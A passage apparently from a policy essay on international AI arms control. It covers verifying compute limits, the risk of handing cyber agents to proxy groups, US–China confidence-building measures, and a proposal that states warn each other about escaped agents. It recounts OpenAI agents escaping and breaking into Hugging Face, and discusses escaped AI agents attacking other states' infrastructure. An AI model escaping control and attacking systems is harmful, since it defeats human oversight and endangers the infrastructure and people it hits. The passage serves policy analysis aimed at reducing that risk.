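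States can check compliance with some useful limits without looking inside a model. They can count chips, observe large data centres from satellites and compare the centres' electricity use with what their owners declare. Such checks would reveal a huge training project more easily than a cyber agent on a few rented machines, so they suit the problem Hendrycks and colleagues describe much better than the one Dubber and Lazar describe.

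For cyber agents, Dubber and Lazar put more weight on what each state can do alone. They urge governments not to give these agents to proxy groups, which may be careless with them, and to avoid operations that could leak the agents' code. A government might follow this advice even without a treaty, because an agent that escaped from a contractor could damage that government's own power stations as easily as another state's. But proxies are useful to governments because they are deniable. It would also be hard to tell whether a state had stopped using them, as the loose ties between China and groups such as Storm-0940 suggest.

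Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for full arms control and recommend confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and contact without requiring either side to give anything up. The dialogue on AI that the United States and China announced in September 2026 is a natural place to discuss them. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence, and they advise the United States not to provoke it into doing so. If they are right, the two governments still have some time to agree on modest measures before either has to decide whether to attack the other's data centres.

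An arrangement for states to report escaped agents to each other would be a sensible start. If the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had instead broken into a Chinese bank or power company, officials in Beijing would have seen an American AI system attacking their country and would have had little reason to believe it was an accident. A quick warning from the United States, with the technical details needed to find and remove the agents, would have given them a reason to believe it. China would have to decide whether to give a similar warning if one of its own systems escaped. Either government would have to admit an embarrassing failure and reveal something about how its agents work, but if it stayed silent, the other could assume the attack was deliberate.
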